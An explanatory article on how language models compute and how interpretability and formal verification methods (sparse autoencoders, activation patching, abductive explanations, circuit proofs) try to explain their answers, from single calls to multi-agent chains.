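# Explaining what language models compute, from a single prompt to chains of agents

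## What happens in a language-model call, and what would explain it?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chat assistants, coding tools and research agents work by making calls to such models. A call is one run of the model, from the prompt to the finished output. The prompt is everything the model receives in that run, including instructions, documents and earlier messages as well as the user's question. Engineers write the training procedure and can inspect every number inside the trained network, but they cannot easily tell from those numbers why a given prompt led to a given answer. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, has made some progress in explaining single calls. Less is known about systems in which several calls pass text to one another, and no general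 theory yet predicts such a system's behavior from the prompts its calls receive.

### One call, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Before the network runs, software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a serial number may take a dozen. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers fixed by training for that vocabulary entry. Some models also encode the token's position at this point, and others do so during the attention step described below.

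The embedding is the starting value of the token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the token at a given layer of the model. Each layer then adds two contributions to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

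where $h_\ell$ stands for the hidden states of all tokens after that layer. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the hidden states along the way.)

The attention term moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three shorter lists from every hidden state: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update token $t$, the head compares the query of $t$ with the keys of $t$ and of all earlier tokens, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of the values:

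$$\Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'}\, v_{t'}, \qquad A_{t,t'} = \operatorname{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t^{\top} k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key lists, and $W_O$ is a matrix that converts the mix back to the length of a hidden state. A head can use this process to carry information about "valve" to the position of "it" in "The technician fitted the valve backwards, so it leaked".

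The other term comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which operates only on the current position (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). The MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. It multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, such as setting negative entries to zero, and maps the result back to the original length. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the MLP layers as the likely place for more abstract processing, and Barez and colleagues write that these layers often retrieve facts.

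Since every layer only adds, the hidden state after the last layer $L$ is a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\big).$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It makes transformers easier to analyse because researchers can split the final state into its terms and see which words each layer made more likely. But the terms are not independent. Layer 20, for example, computes its term from the sum of all the earlier ones, so deleting an early term also changes the later ones, and a small early term can affect the output more than its size suggests.

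To get from the last token's final hidden state to a prediction, the model multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. The result is one score, or logit, $z_i$ for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If there were only three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. A 150-word summary takes around 200 passes. Two calls with the same prompt can produce different answers, because one early draw changes the input to every later pass. Studying the network can therefore explain why "valve" had a probability of 66.5%, but it can't fully explain why "valve" was drawn instead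 of the 24.5% token, because that was partly luck.

A conversation with a language model is a prompt divided by convention into labelled parts. The labels, called chat roles, include "system", "user", "assistant" and "tool", which mark the developer's standing instructions, the person's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of tools. Software writes the labels into the prompt as special marker tokens, which go through the same equations as every other token. The architecture has no separate input for system instructions, so if a model gives them priority over a user's message, that behavior comes from training.

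### Features, and the tools for finding them

A hidden state typically holds thousands of numbers, and a single number seldom has a clear meaning. Researchers found that many individual neurons respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, so they turned to directions in the space of hidden states. Here, a feature is a direction $\phi$ in that space that represents one property of the text, such as "this passage concerns equipment failure". The projection $\phi^{\top}h$ measures how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues also allow features to be curved shapes, and they require more than correlation, in that changing the feature should also change the behaviour associated with the concept. Even if a direction turns refusals on and off, the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

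Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores many more features than its hidden states have dimensions. A 4,000-dimensional space can fit only 4,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can fit vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Using these directions causes interference, meaning that each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of the others. Superposition would explain the muddled neurons, but other explanations might too, and the survey lists it among the field's hypotheses that are "not yet rigorously proven".

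A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that tries to undo superposition. It rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give, encoding and decoding look like this:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(h - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,c + b_{dec}.$$

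The list $c$ has one entry per feature and is much longer than $h$. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\|c\|_1$, where the first term penalises an inaccurate copy and the second penalises total activation. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse copy. These formulas don't refer to meaning, so people or another language model label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active. How far those labels can be trusted is a separate question.

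When researchers already know which property to look for, they can train a linear probe, a simple classifier (often a logistic regression) that learns from labelled examples to predict that property from hidden states. Accurate predictions show that the hidden states contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state or in the output of one component. The researcher copies that state or output from one run into another and measures how the model's output changes. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower in Paris and another about the Colosseum in Rome. They copy a state from the Eiffel run into the Colosseum run and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" this restores.

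$$\text{Effect} = \frac{P(\text{patched}) - P(\text{corrupted})}{P(\text{clean}) - P(\text{corrupted})}$$

If "Paris" has probability 0.9 in the clean Eiffel run, 0.1 in the corrupted Colosseum run and 0.7 after the patch, the effect is 0.75. Researchers can combine many such tests to identify a circuit, a part of the network that is supposed to produce a given behaviour by itself. But according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains only 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour, and the rest comes from parts of the network outside the circuit.

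### From one call to a chain

An agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly to pursue a task. It has a role, a prompt and possibly memory and tools. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Van Duijn and colleagues call the program that runs the agent the harness. It builds each prompt, manages the system instructions, runs the tools and processes the answers. It also stores whatever the agent appears to remember from one call to the next and puts it back into the prompt.

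A chain is several calls in which the output of one becomes part of the prompt of another. An invented case with two calls is enough to show most of the difficulties. A pump at a chemical plant has failed, and the incident report runs to forty pages. Near the front, it describes how an operator silenced an alarm during the night shift. On page 31, a maintenance log records that a technician had fitted a valve backwards three weeks earlier, and this was the actual cause. The summarising call receives the whole document $R$ with an instruction $I_1$ to condense it to 150 words. The diagnosing call receives only the summary $S$, with an instruction $I_2$ to name the cause, and produces the answer $A$:

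$$S \sim p(\,\cdot \mid R, I_1), \qquad A \sim p(\,\cdot \mid S, I_2).$$

Suppose the summary includes the alarm but omits the valve, and the chain's answer is "operator error". The summarising call's hidden states may well have represented the valve clearly, but only the text of the summary passed from that call to the diagnosing call.

Chains that do real work are far larger. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic, one lead and 999 helpers, that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours while sharing work through a database and a common file repository. Anthropic calls this a "toy experiment", but the proof is serious mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) had presented the first complete computer-checked proof two months earlier, after 11 days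 and 13 million lines of code. Martin wrote that early attempts at that first proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The 1,000-agent run produced about two billion tokens, whereas most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token. A computer can check every line of a proof, so nobody has to understand how the team produced it, but there is no such checker for the diagnosis of an accident. Raza, Radwan and colleagues conclude in *Transparency in Agentic AI* that explanation methods built for single-step predictions serve agents poorly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says "we know very little" about how agents behave together in complex real settings, where harmless individual quirks might compound.

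### What "why did it answer that?" can mean

Someone at the plant who asks why the chain answered "operator error" could mean several different questions, and a good answer to one may be useless for another.

They may want to know which words mattered. Input attribution methods score each token of a prompt by its influence on the output, and in the diagnosing call the high scores would probably fall on "operator" and "silenced". Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, put a general form on such local explanations. Given the model $f$ and a prompt $x$, one looks for a simple function $g$ that behaves like $f$ on the set $\mathcal{N}_x$ of prompts close to $x$:

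$$\underset{g}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}(f, g; \mathcal{N}_x) + \lambda\,\Omega(g).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}$ measures the mismatch between $g$ and $f$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The explanation depends heavily on how one measures that mismatch and how much accuracy one will give up for simplicity. Different attribution methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction. Worse, Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some of these methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, which makes it doubtful that they explain that model.

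A list of active features describes the model's internal state in terms of meaning. For example, an SAE might show that a feature for human error was active just before the answer, even though the word "error" doesn't appear in the summary. This is evidence of how the model represented the situation, but the feature may not have influenced the output.

Finding which parts of the network produced "operator error" requires an intervention such as patching, which needs a second prompt for comparison. One could remove the alarm sentence from the summary, run the model on this version, and test which hidden states bring "operator error" back when copied over from the original run. The result depends on the second prompt. If that prompt were a summary that mentions the valve, different parts of the network may matter, and neither result would be wrong.

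None of this settles which call was responsible. One test is to give the diagnosing call the full incident report. If it now names the valve, the omission in the summary changed the diagnosis. Responsibility would still be unclear, because the summarising call kept to its 150 words, the diagnosing call could have replied that the summary did not establish a cause, and a person made the diagnosing call depend on the summary. Failure attribution, the search for the agent and the step that caused a chain to fail, therefore depends partly on what each call was supposed to do, which cannot be learned by measuring hidden states.

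Asking a model to explain its answer produces another output that needs explaining. Atakishiyev and colleagues warn that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match how it reached its answer. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, which is a much stricter requirement than sounding plausible.

### Three strengths of explanation

Explanations also differ in how far one can rely on them. A formal guarantee is a statement proved for every input in a stated set. For the diagnosing call, one might be that "operator error" remains the most probable answer as long as the summary contains the alarm sentence, whatever tokens fill five other positions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, those five positions allow about $3 \times 10^{23}$ different summaries. That is too many to test, and a million successful tests wouldn't prove the statement. Formal explanations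 try to prove it for all the summaries at once by reasoning about the network's equations.

Other theorems depend on assumptions about the system. If the diagnosing call receives nothing about the incident except the summary, its answer cannot carry more information about the incident report than the summary does. This is true of any model, however capable, and we can know it without examining the network's internals. But the theorem no longer applies if the call has a tool that opens the original file. In a real system with shared files and databases, checking the assumption may be harder than the mathematics.

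Most of what researchers know about language models consists of patterns measured on certain models, with certain prompts, under a certain metric. The 60–80% figure for circuits is one example. Such a finding can be well supported and still not hold for another model or a differently worded prompt.

A stronger kind of statement is not necessarily more useful. An engineer at the plant would probably learn more from error rates on a thousand real incident reports than from a guarantee about five token positions. An argument can also combine different kinds of statement, since a theorem is only as reliable in practice as the evidence for its assumptions. The case for SAEs is an example. Based on older work on sparse coding, Barez and colleagues are fairly confident that a dictionary can recover the features if hidden states really are sums of a few fixed directions. Experiments support that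 assumption for some concepts and contradict it for others.

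## What can be proved about why a network gave its answer?

A formal guarantee about a network's answer requires first choosing which parts of the input may vary and by how much. Researchers in formal explainability, the field that looks for such guarantees, mostly ask which parts of an input were enough to determine the answer. More recently, some have asked the same question about parts of the network. Both approaches have produced guarantees for image classifiers and toy transformers, but not for large language models.

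### Enough to fix an answer, and enough to change it

Suppose a classifier $f$ assigns class $c$ to an input $v$. A set $S$ of its features is sufficient if keeping those features at their values in $v$ guarantees the class, whatever values the other features take:

$$\forall x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i\in S} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow f(x)=c.$$

"Feature" here means one entry of the input, such as a pixel, not a direction in the space of hidden states. The complete set of features is always sufficient, but listing them all explains nothing. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the term "abductive explanation" only for a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed.

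One can also ask what would have changed the answer. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a contrastive reason as a set $S$ of features for which some new values alter the prediction while all other features stay as they were:

$$\exists z:\ f(z_S;\, v_{\bar S}) \neq f(v).$$

Here $(z_S; v_{\bar S})$ is the input that takes the features in $S$ from $z$ and the rest from $v$. Again, the minimal sets are the interesting ones.

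For example, an automatic shutdown system might stop a pump if someone has armed the system ($x_1$) and at least one of two sensors detects overheating ($x_2$, $x_3$), so $f = x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3)$. Suppose all three inputs are 1, so the pump stops. Fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ at 1 guarantees this whatever $x_3$ is, and so does fixing $x_1$ and $x_3$. Fixing only $x_1$ is not enough because both sensors could read 0, and fixing only the two sensors is not enough because someone could disarm the system. The abductive explanations are therefore $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_1,x_3\}$. Keeping the pump running would require changing either $x_1$ or both sensor readings, so the contrastive explanations are $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3\}$.

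Each family consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other, so either one determines the other. A set "hits" a family if it shares at least one member with every set in the family, and a hitting set is minimal if dropping any of its members would leave some set unhit. The sets $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3\}$ have two minimal hitting sets, $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_1,x_3\}$, which form the abductive family. The minimal hitting sets of the abductive family are $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3\}$.

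This holds for any classifier. If $S$ misses a contrastive set, meaning it contains no element of that set, then the whole set is free to change and the answer can change as a result, so $S$ is not sufficient. Conversely, if $S$ is not sufficient, some change outside $S$ alters the answer, so $S$ misses a contrastive set. The duality is useful in practice because an algorithm can collect contrastive sets, which are sometimes easier to find, and use a hitting-set solver to compute small abductive explanations from them.

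Even this system has two correct answers to "why did the pump stop?", and an engineer who receives only $\{x_1,x_2\}$ would not learn that the other sensor would have sufficed. Both answers are true, but Izza and colleagues point out that popular heuristic methods can return a false one, such as an explanation of a declined loan that also fits applications the same model approves. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by running two heuristic methods, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each of three datasets and checking whether the pixels they selected fixed the class. The pixels did so for 25% and 22% of the handwritten digits, and for 3% and 0% of CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since both methods aim for sets that are nearly sufficient, and a set can fail the strict test because of one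 very unusual input.

### How a verifier checks that a set is enough

A person can check all eight combinations of three binary inputs by hand, but can't list every possible variation of a handwritten digit image, which has 784 pixels with continuous values. A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether any input in a given set makes a network produce a forbidden kind of output. To test whether a set $S$ of pixels is sufficient for the network's answer, we fix those pixels, let every other pixel change by at most some $\epsilon$, and have the verifier search for an input that the network classifies differently. If none exists, $S$ is sufficient within that range.

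*Explaining, Fast and Slow* works through a network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and two classes. On the input $(0,1,1)$, class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the network picks class 2. If inputs 2 and 3 stay at 1 while input 1 ranges from 0 to 1, the first hidden neuron, which computes $2x_1+2x_2+x_3$, has a value between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through to the output gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. Class 2 therefore wins for every value of input 1 in that range, so the values of inputs 2 and 3 are sufficient to guarantee the network's answer.

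Range arithmetic is fast but crude, because it allows every neuron to take its worst value at once, even when no single input could cause that. So even if the two ranges had overlapped, there might have been no counterexample.

An exact answer requires much more work. In a network that uses the ReLU function, each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once one knows which neurons do which, the network is linear and the rest is easy to calculate. But $N$ neurons have up to $2^N$ such patterns, about $10^{30}$ for 100 neurons. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which means that one can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The problem is this hard because ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. For inputs of 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ computes "a and b", and $1-a$ computes "not a". With some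 extra neurons that force the inputs to be 0 or 1, one can turn any logical formula into a network that has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of 0s and 1s makes the formula true. A fast general verifier could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. This is a worst-case result, and verifiers handle many real networks far faster than trying all $2^N$ patterns would take.

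Finding a minimal set takes many such queries. The standard method starts with all features fixed and goes through them one at a time, releasing each feature if the rest are still sufficient without it. One pass is enough because fixing more features can never break a guarantee, so a feature that could not be released early on cannot be released later. A digit image with 784 pixels therefore takes 784 queries. The smallest sufficient set is even harder to find, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* cites a proof that for neural networks this problem belongs to a class that theorists believe is harder than NP.

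Instead of certainty, one could require only that the answer stay the same with probability at least $\delta$ when the features in the set are fixed and the others are drawn at random. This often gives smaller explanations, but the one-pass search is no longer justified, because fixing an extra feature can lower this probability. In the pump example with input $(1,0,1)$, only the second sensor reports overheating. With $x_1$ fixed and the sensors random, the pump stops with probability 3/4. Also fixing $x_2$ at 0 lowers the probability to 1/2.

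*Unifying Formal Explanations* shows that finding a minimal probabilistic explanation of one neural network prediction is NP-hard, even if the random inputs come from a fixed dataset. Averaging the same probability over all the inputs in the dataset restores the missing property, so a simple search can find a minimal set of features in polynomial time for any model that runs efficiently. This search identifies the features the model generally relies on, but it doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

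### How far the search has scaled

Two obvious ways to speed up the search are to shrink the network and to release many pixels at once. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* shrinks the network by merging neurons that behave similarly, then widens the output ranges to cover the error this causes. Any set that is sufficient for the merged network is then sufficient for the original, but the converse can fail. In the toy example, input 3 alone is enough to fix the original network's answer. Merging all three hidden neurons makes this impossible to prove, because the class ranges become 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap. Merging only two of them gives ranges of 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which are separate, so the proof succeeds.

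The algorithm, called abstraction and refinement, starts with a network whose neurons have been heavily merged and splits them only when it has to. When the merged network yields a counterexample, the algorithm runs that input through the original network. If the original also changes its answer, the pixel must stay in the explanation. If not, the merging caused the counterexample, and the algorithm tries again with a slightly larger network. Given enough time, it finds the same explanation as the standard search. The average time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds for CIFAR-10, and from about 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. These savings are useful, but explaining one small picture can still take hours.

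Releasing many pixels at once is risky, as the pump shows. With all inputs at 1, either sensor is free to change by itself, but releasing both breaks the guarantee. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, get around this by adding up how much damage a group of pixels could do together. Their method computes linear bounds on the network's output. For each rival class $i$, these give a worst-case margin $\bar b^i$, which is negative when the rival is behind, and for each pixel $j$ the most it could help that rival, $c_{i,j}$. Releasing a whole group $A$ is safe if

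$$\max_{i\neq c}\Big(\bar b^i+\sum_{j\in A}c_{i,j}\Big)\le 0.$$

In an example from the paper, rivals 1 and 2 are behind by 10 and 20 points. Releasing one pixel could give them 2 and 8 points, a second 7 and 4, and a third 3 and 3. The method releases the third pixel first because it uses up the smallest share of any lead. It can then release the first pixel, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Releasing the second would bring rival 1's total to 12, more than the lead of 10, so that pixel stays fixed. After each round, the method recomputes the bounds under a tighter limit on how many further pixels may change together.

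The largest test used a ResNet, an image network with shortcut connections between layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. One round of FAME released about 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds released 476 on average, in about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. For the full procedure, which includes a final check of single pixels, the paper gives an average of 241 and does not explain the difference. Either way, the explanation keeps more than half of the pixels. It is minimal only relative to the approximate bounds, so some of the remaining pixels may be irrelevant.

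The guarantee in this test covers only changes of at most 2 of 255 brightness levels to each released pixel, and the network had been trained specifically to withstand changes of that size. The proof therefore shows that changing about half the pixels by an invisible amount cannot change the label, but it doesn't show that those pixels are irrelevant to whether the network classifies an image as a frog or a truck.

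### From inputs to circuits

An abductive explanation identifies parts of the input but doesn't explain the computation between input and output. A circuit is supposed to explain that computation. Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing everything outside it with fixed values, such as zeros or averages, and comparing its output with the full network's on a sample of inputs. Even if the outputs match in this test, they may differ on an input just outside the sample or with other replacement values.

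Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace both spot checks with proofs. Write $G$ for the full network, $C$ for the circuit and $\overline C$ for everything outside it. The circuit is input-robust on a continuous set $\mathcal Z$ of inputs, for fixed replacement values $\alpha$ and a tolerance $\delta$, if

$$\forall z\in\mathcal Z:\quad \|f_C(z\mid \overline C=\alpha)-f_G(z)\|_p\le\delta.$$

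It is patching-robust if the replacement values may vary instead. For each reference input $x_j$,

$$\forall \alpha\in\mathcal H_{\overline C}(\mathcal Z):\quad \|f_C(x_j\mid \overline C=\alpha)-f_G(x_j)\|_p\le\delta,$$

where $\mathcal H_{\overline C}(\mathcal Z)$ contains all the values that the outside components can take when the full network runs on an input from $\mathcal Z$.

A verifier takes one network as input, but these conditions compare two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, which they call a siamese encoding. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the circuit half runs on $x_j$, while the full network runs on any $z$ in $\mathcal Z$ and supplies the activations for the components outside the circuit. Combining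 the two encodings lets the verifier certify both properties in one query.

The experiments covered four small image networks. For each group of three images (all of one class for classification tasks), a greedy search removed components as long as the smaller circuit still passed a test. One version of the search tested the circuit on samples, and the other required a proof of input robustness.

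| Network's task | Components | Circuit size, sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time, sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s / 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s / 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s / 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s / 180 s |

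All the circuits in the proved version were robust by construction. The ordinary circuits failed strikingly often on images very close to the ones used to find them, although adding one to three components was typically enough to repair them. The proofs took thousands of times longer than the ordinary method.

Circuits were just as fragile when the patching values changed. Between 33% and 63% of those found with zeros or averages stayed faithful across the full range of replacement values. Circuits certified as robust to patching were about as large as the ordinary ones, but the CIFAR-10 circuits kept an average of 65.6 of 72 filters (91%), so they explain little about the network even with a proof.

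### Several circuits for one behaviour

People generally prefer a smaller circuit, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues separate four grades with a network of six components that take the exclusive or (XOR, written $\oplus$) of two binary inputs or pass one on:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0.$$

The output is the XOR of all six. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$, so the network computes $x_2$. We call a circuit faithful if it also outputs $x_2$ for every input when we set everything outside it to zero.

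| Grade | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example | Faithfulness checks for $n$ components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks it | All six | About $\log n$, by binary search |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ | Up to about $n^2$, by repeated passes |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $\{v_2,v_4\}$ | About $n$, in one pass, under the condition below |
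| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists | $\{v_1\}$ | Exponential in the worst case |

(The paper's example of a merely quasi-minimal circuit is $v_1$ to $v_5$, but removing any of those five changes the output, so that circuit is also locally minimal. The full network is the cleaner case, since one can remove $v_6$ without any effect.)

The circuit $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ shows why removing components one at a time can mislead. Removing either $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves $\{v_1\}$, which works perfectly. A one-pass search avoids this problem if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove this holds when the test requires both kinds of robustness, the replacement values come from at least as wide a range of inputs as the test inputs, and every mixture of activations from different inputs can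 also be produced by a single input. The last assumption is demanding, and even the XOR network violates it, because $v_2$ and $v_3$ always agree, so no input can produce $v_2=1$ and $v_3=0$.

Under the same condition, the smallest faithful circuits are the smallest hitting sets, meaning the smallest sets that include at least one component from every "blocking set", a group of components whose removal breaks the network. Abductive and contrastive explanations are related in the same way. Finding only the blocking sets of up to three components is enough to give a lower bound on circuit size. In some runs on the digit network, the ordinary greedy search found a circuit that matched this bound, which proves that the circuit was as small as possible.

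None of these grades makes the explanation unique. The XOR network has 64 possible circuits, of which 16 are faithful, and five of those are subset-minimal: $\{v_1\}$, $\{v_2,v_4\}$, $\{v_2,v_5\}$, $\{v_3,v_4\}$ and $\{v_3,v_5\}$. All five agree with the full network on every input, so more tests of this kind could not distinguish them. But they suggest different mechanisms. In $\{v_1\}$ the network reads off $x_2$, whereas in $\{v_2,v_4\}$ it mixes $x_1$ into $x_2$ and then removes it. Choosing $\{v_1\}$ because it is smaller would reflect a preference for simple explanations, not evidence about the network. Components outside $\{v_1\}$ can still affect the output, since deleting $v_2$ alone from the full network changes it.

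Patching doesn't single out one of these five circuits either. If the replacement values all come from the same alternative input, the components outside any of the five always cancel out. A stricter test draws each component's replacement value from a different input. The only faithful circuits are then the one made up of $v_1$ to $v_5$ and the complete network. This almost eliminates the ambiguity, but it also eliminates the simplification, because the explanation now includes every component that ever does anything.

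Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. A 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues, cited by Hadad and colleagues, applies this idea to mechanistic interpretability, and a similar question arises for ideas that several agents might share. The explanation of the XOR network is not identifiable, even with perfect information about inputs and outputs. Trained networks often contain redundant parts too, so a proof that a circuit is faithful probably shows only that it is one way to account for the behaviour, not that it is the only way.

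### Turning a mechanism into a shorter proof

A circuit proof compares part of a network with the whole, but people still have to interpret what that part does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggested a way to test that interpretation too. If researchers understand how a model works, they should be able to use that understanding to prove something about its accuracy with less computation than trying every input would take. They could then measure the quality of the explanation by how short the proof is and how strong its result is.

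"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to read four integers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to run them all, which gives a true average accuracy of 99.92%. This brute-force proof takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of how the transformers work.

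The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers and the direct path around the head have little effect on the answer.

A proof can use these facts to avoid checking every sequence. Since attention takes a weighted average, a model that gives the right answer on certain simple sequences must also give it on their mixtures. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers (the largest, the last, and one other), while allowing for the worst-case order. This takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and still proves an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average.

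Shortening the proof further requires using the rest of the mechanism. If the attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, a proof can replace a large table of scores with a single list and a bound on the error. These proofs take about $2^{21}$ or $2^{22}$ operations, but the best of them guaranteed only about 70% accuracy, others around 30%, and some practically nothing, although the models were right 99.9% of the time. The guarantees were weak because the simplified account left out small effects, which each proof then had to assume were as harmful as possible. Models whose attention scores fitted the simplification better tended to get better bounds from proofs of the same length, which supports the idea that the bound measures how faithful the account is.

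The paper calls the main obstacle compounding structureless errors. After researchers have described the part of a matrix that they understand, a small remainder that looks like noise is left. Such remainders mostly cancel in practice, but a proof can't rely on this without a reason. If 100 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, but in the worst case it is 1. The gap between the typical and worst cases grows much faster when matrices are multiplied. In these models, the full table of attention scores is very close to its simple approximation, with a main component about 620 times larger than the next. But approximating each of the matrices that produce the table, and assuming the worst about how the errors combine, made the bound useless.

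This happened in a model with a single layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up across a network's layers. If so, a complete worst-case proof would have to be long even if people understood the mechanism well. They suggest settling for arguments about typical cases, which would be easier to scale but would not guarantee anything about a rare or deliberately constructed input.

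The 2024 paper also tested 604 more models with other sequence lengths. Hadad and colleagues list one later extension, a 2025 paper by Wu, Jaburi, Gross and others on networks that learn group operations. These are a family of mathematical rules that includes addition on a clock face. Learning them is a more complex task than finding a maximum, but it still has an exact definition and a known correct answer. "Diagnose the cause of this accident" has neither, so even with a perfect account of the mechanism, we would not know what theorem to prove.

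### What stands in the way for language models

Size is the most obvious barrier. According to Hadad and colleagues, modern verifiers can handle image networks with millions of parameters, while large language models have billions or more. The architecture adds to the difficulty. Exact methods rely on a network being linear once the active ReLUs are known, but attention remains nonlinear because it multiplies queries by keys and applies a softmax. Approximate bounds can cover such functions but become looser with depth, and FAME's first round released only five or six pixels on a ResNet with seven main layers. Hadad and colleagues still list transformers among the major challenges for verification. Their approach and the others will work on more networks as verifiers improve, but faster software would not remove the remaining difficulties.

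A guarantee also needs a stated set of inputs, and there is no agreed set for text. For images, "every pixel may change by at most 2 brightness levels" is a crude but workable definition of "looks the same". For text, one could let the model's embeddings vary continuously, but most points between two embeddings don't correspond to any word. One could also allow any token in certain positions, as in the earlier guarantee about five token positions, but the set would then include nonsense and sentences with the opposite meaning. For example, adding one word turns "The operator silenced the alarm" into "The operator never silenced the alarm", and a good diagnosis should change as a result. It should stay the same for a paraphrase, even one that replaces every word.

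Boumazouza and colleagues note that their method can accept discrete inputs, and Bassan, Elboher and colleagues discuss an extension to language. Neither solves the problem of deciding what to prove. A verifier can check every replacement on a list of synonyms, but the result is only as good as the list. Someone who knows the plant has to judge whether "shut off" and "silenced" mean the same thing in an incident report.

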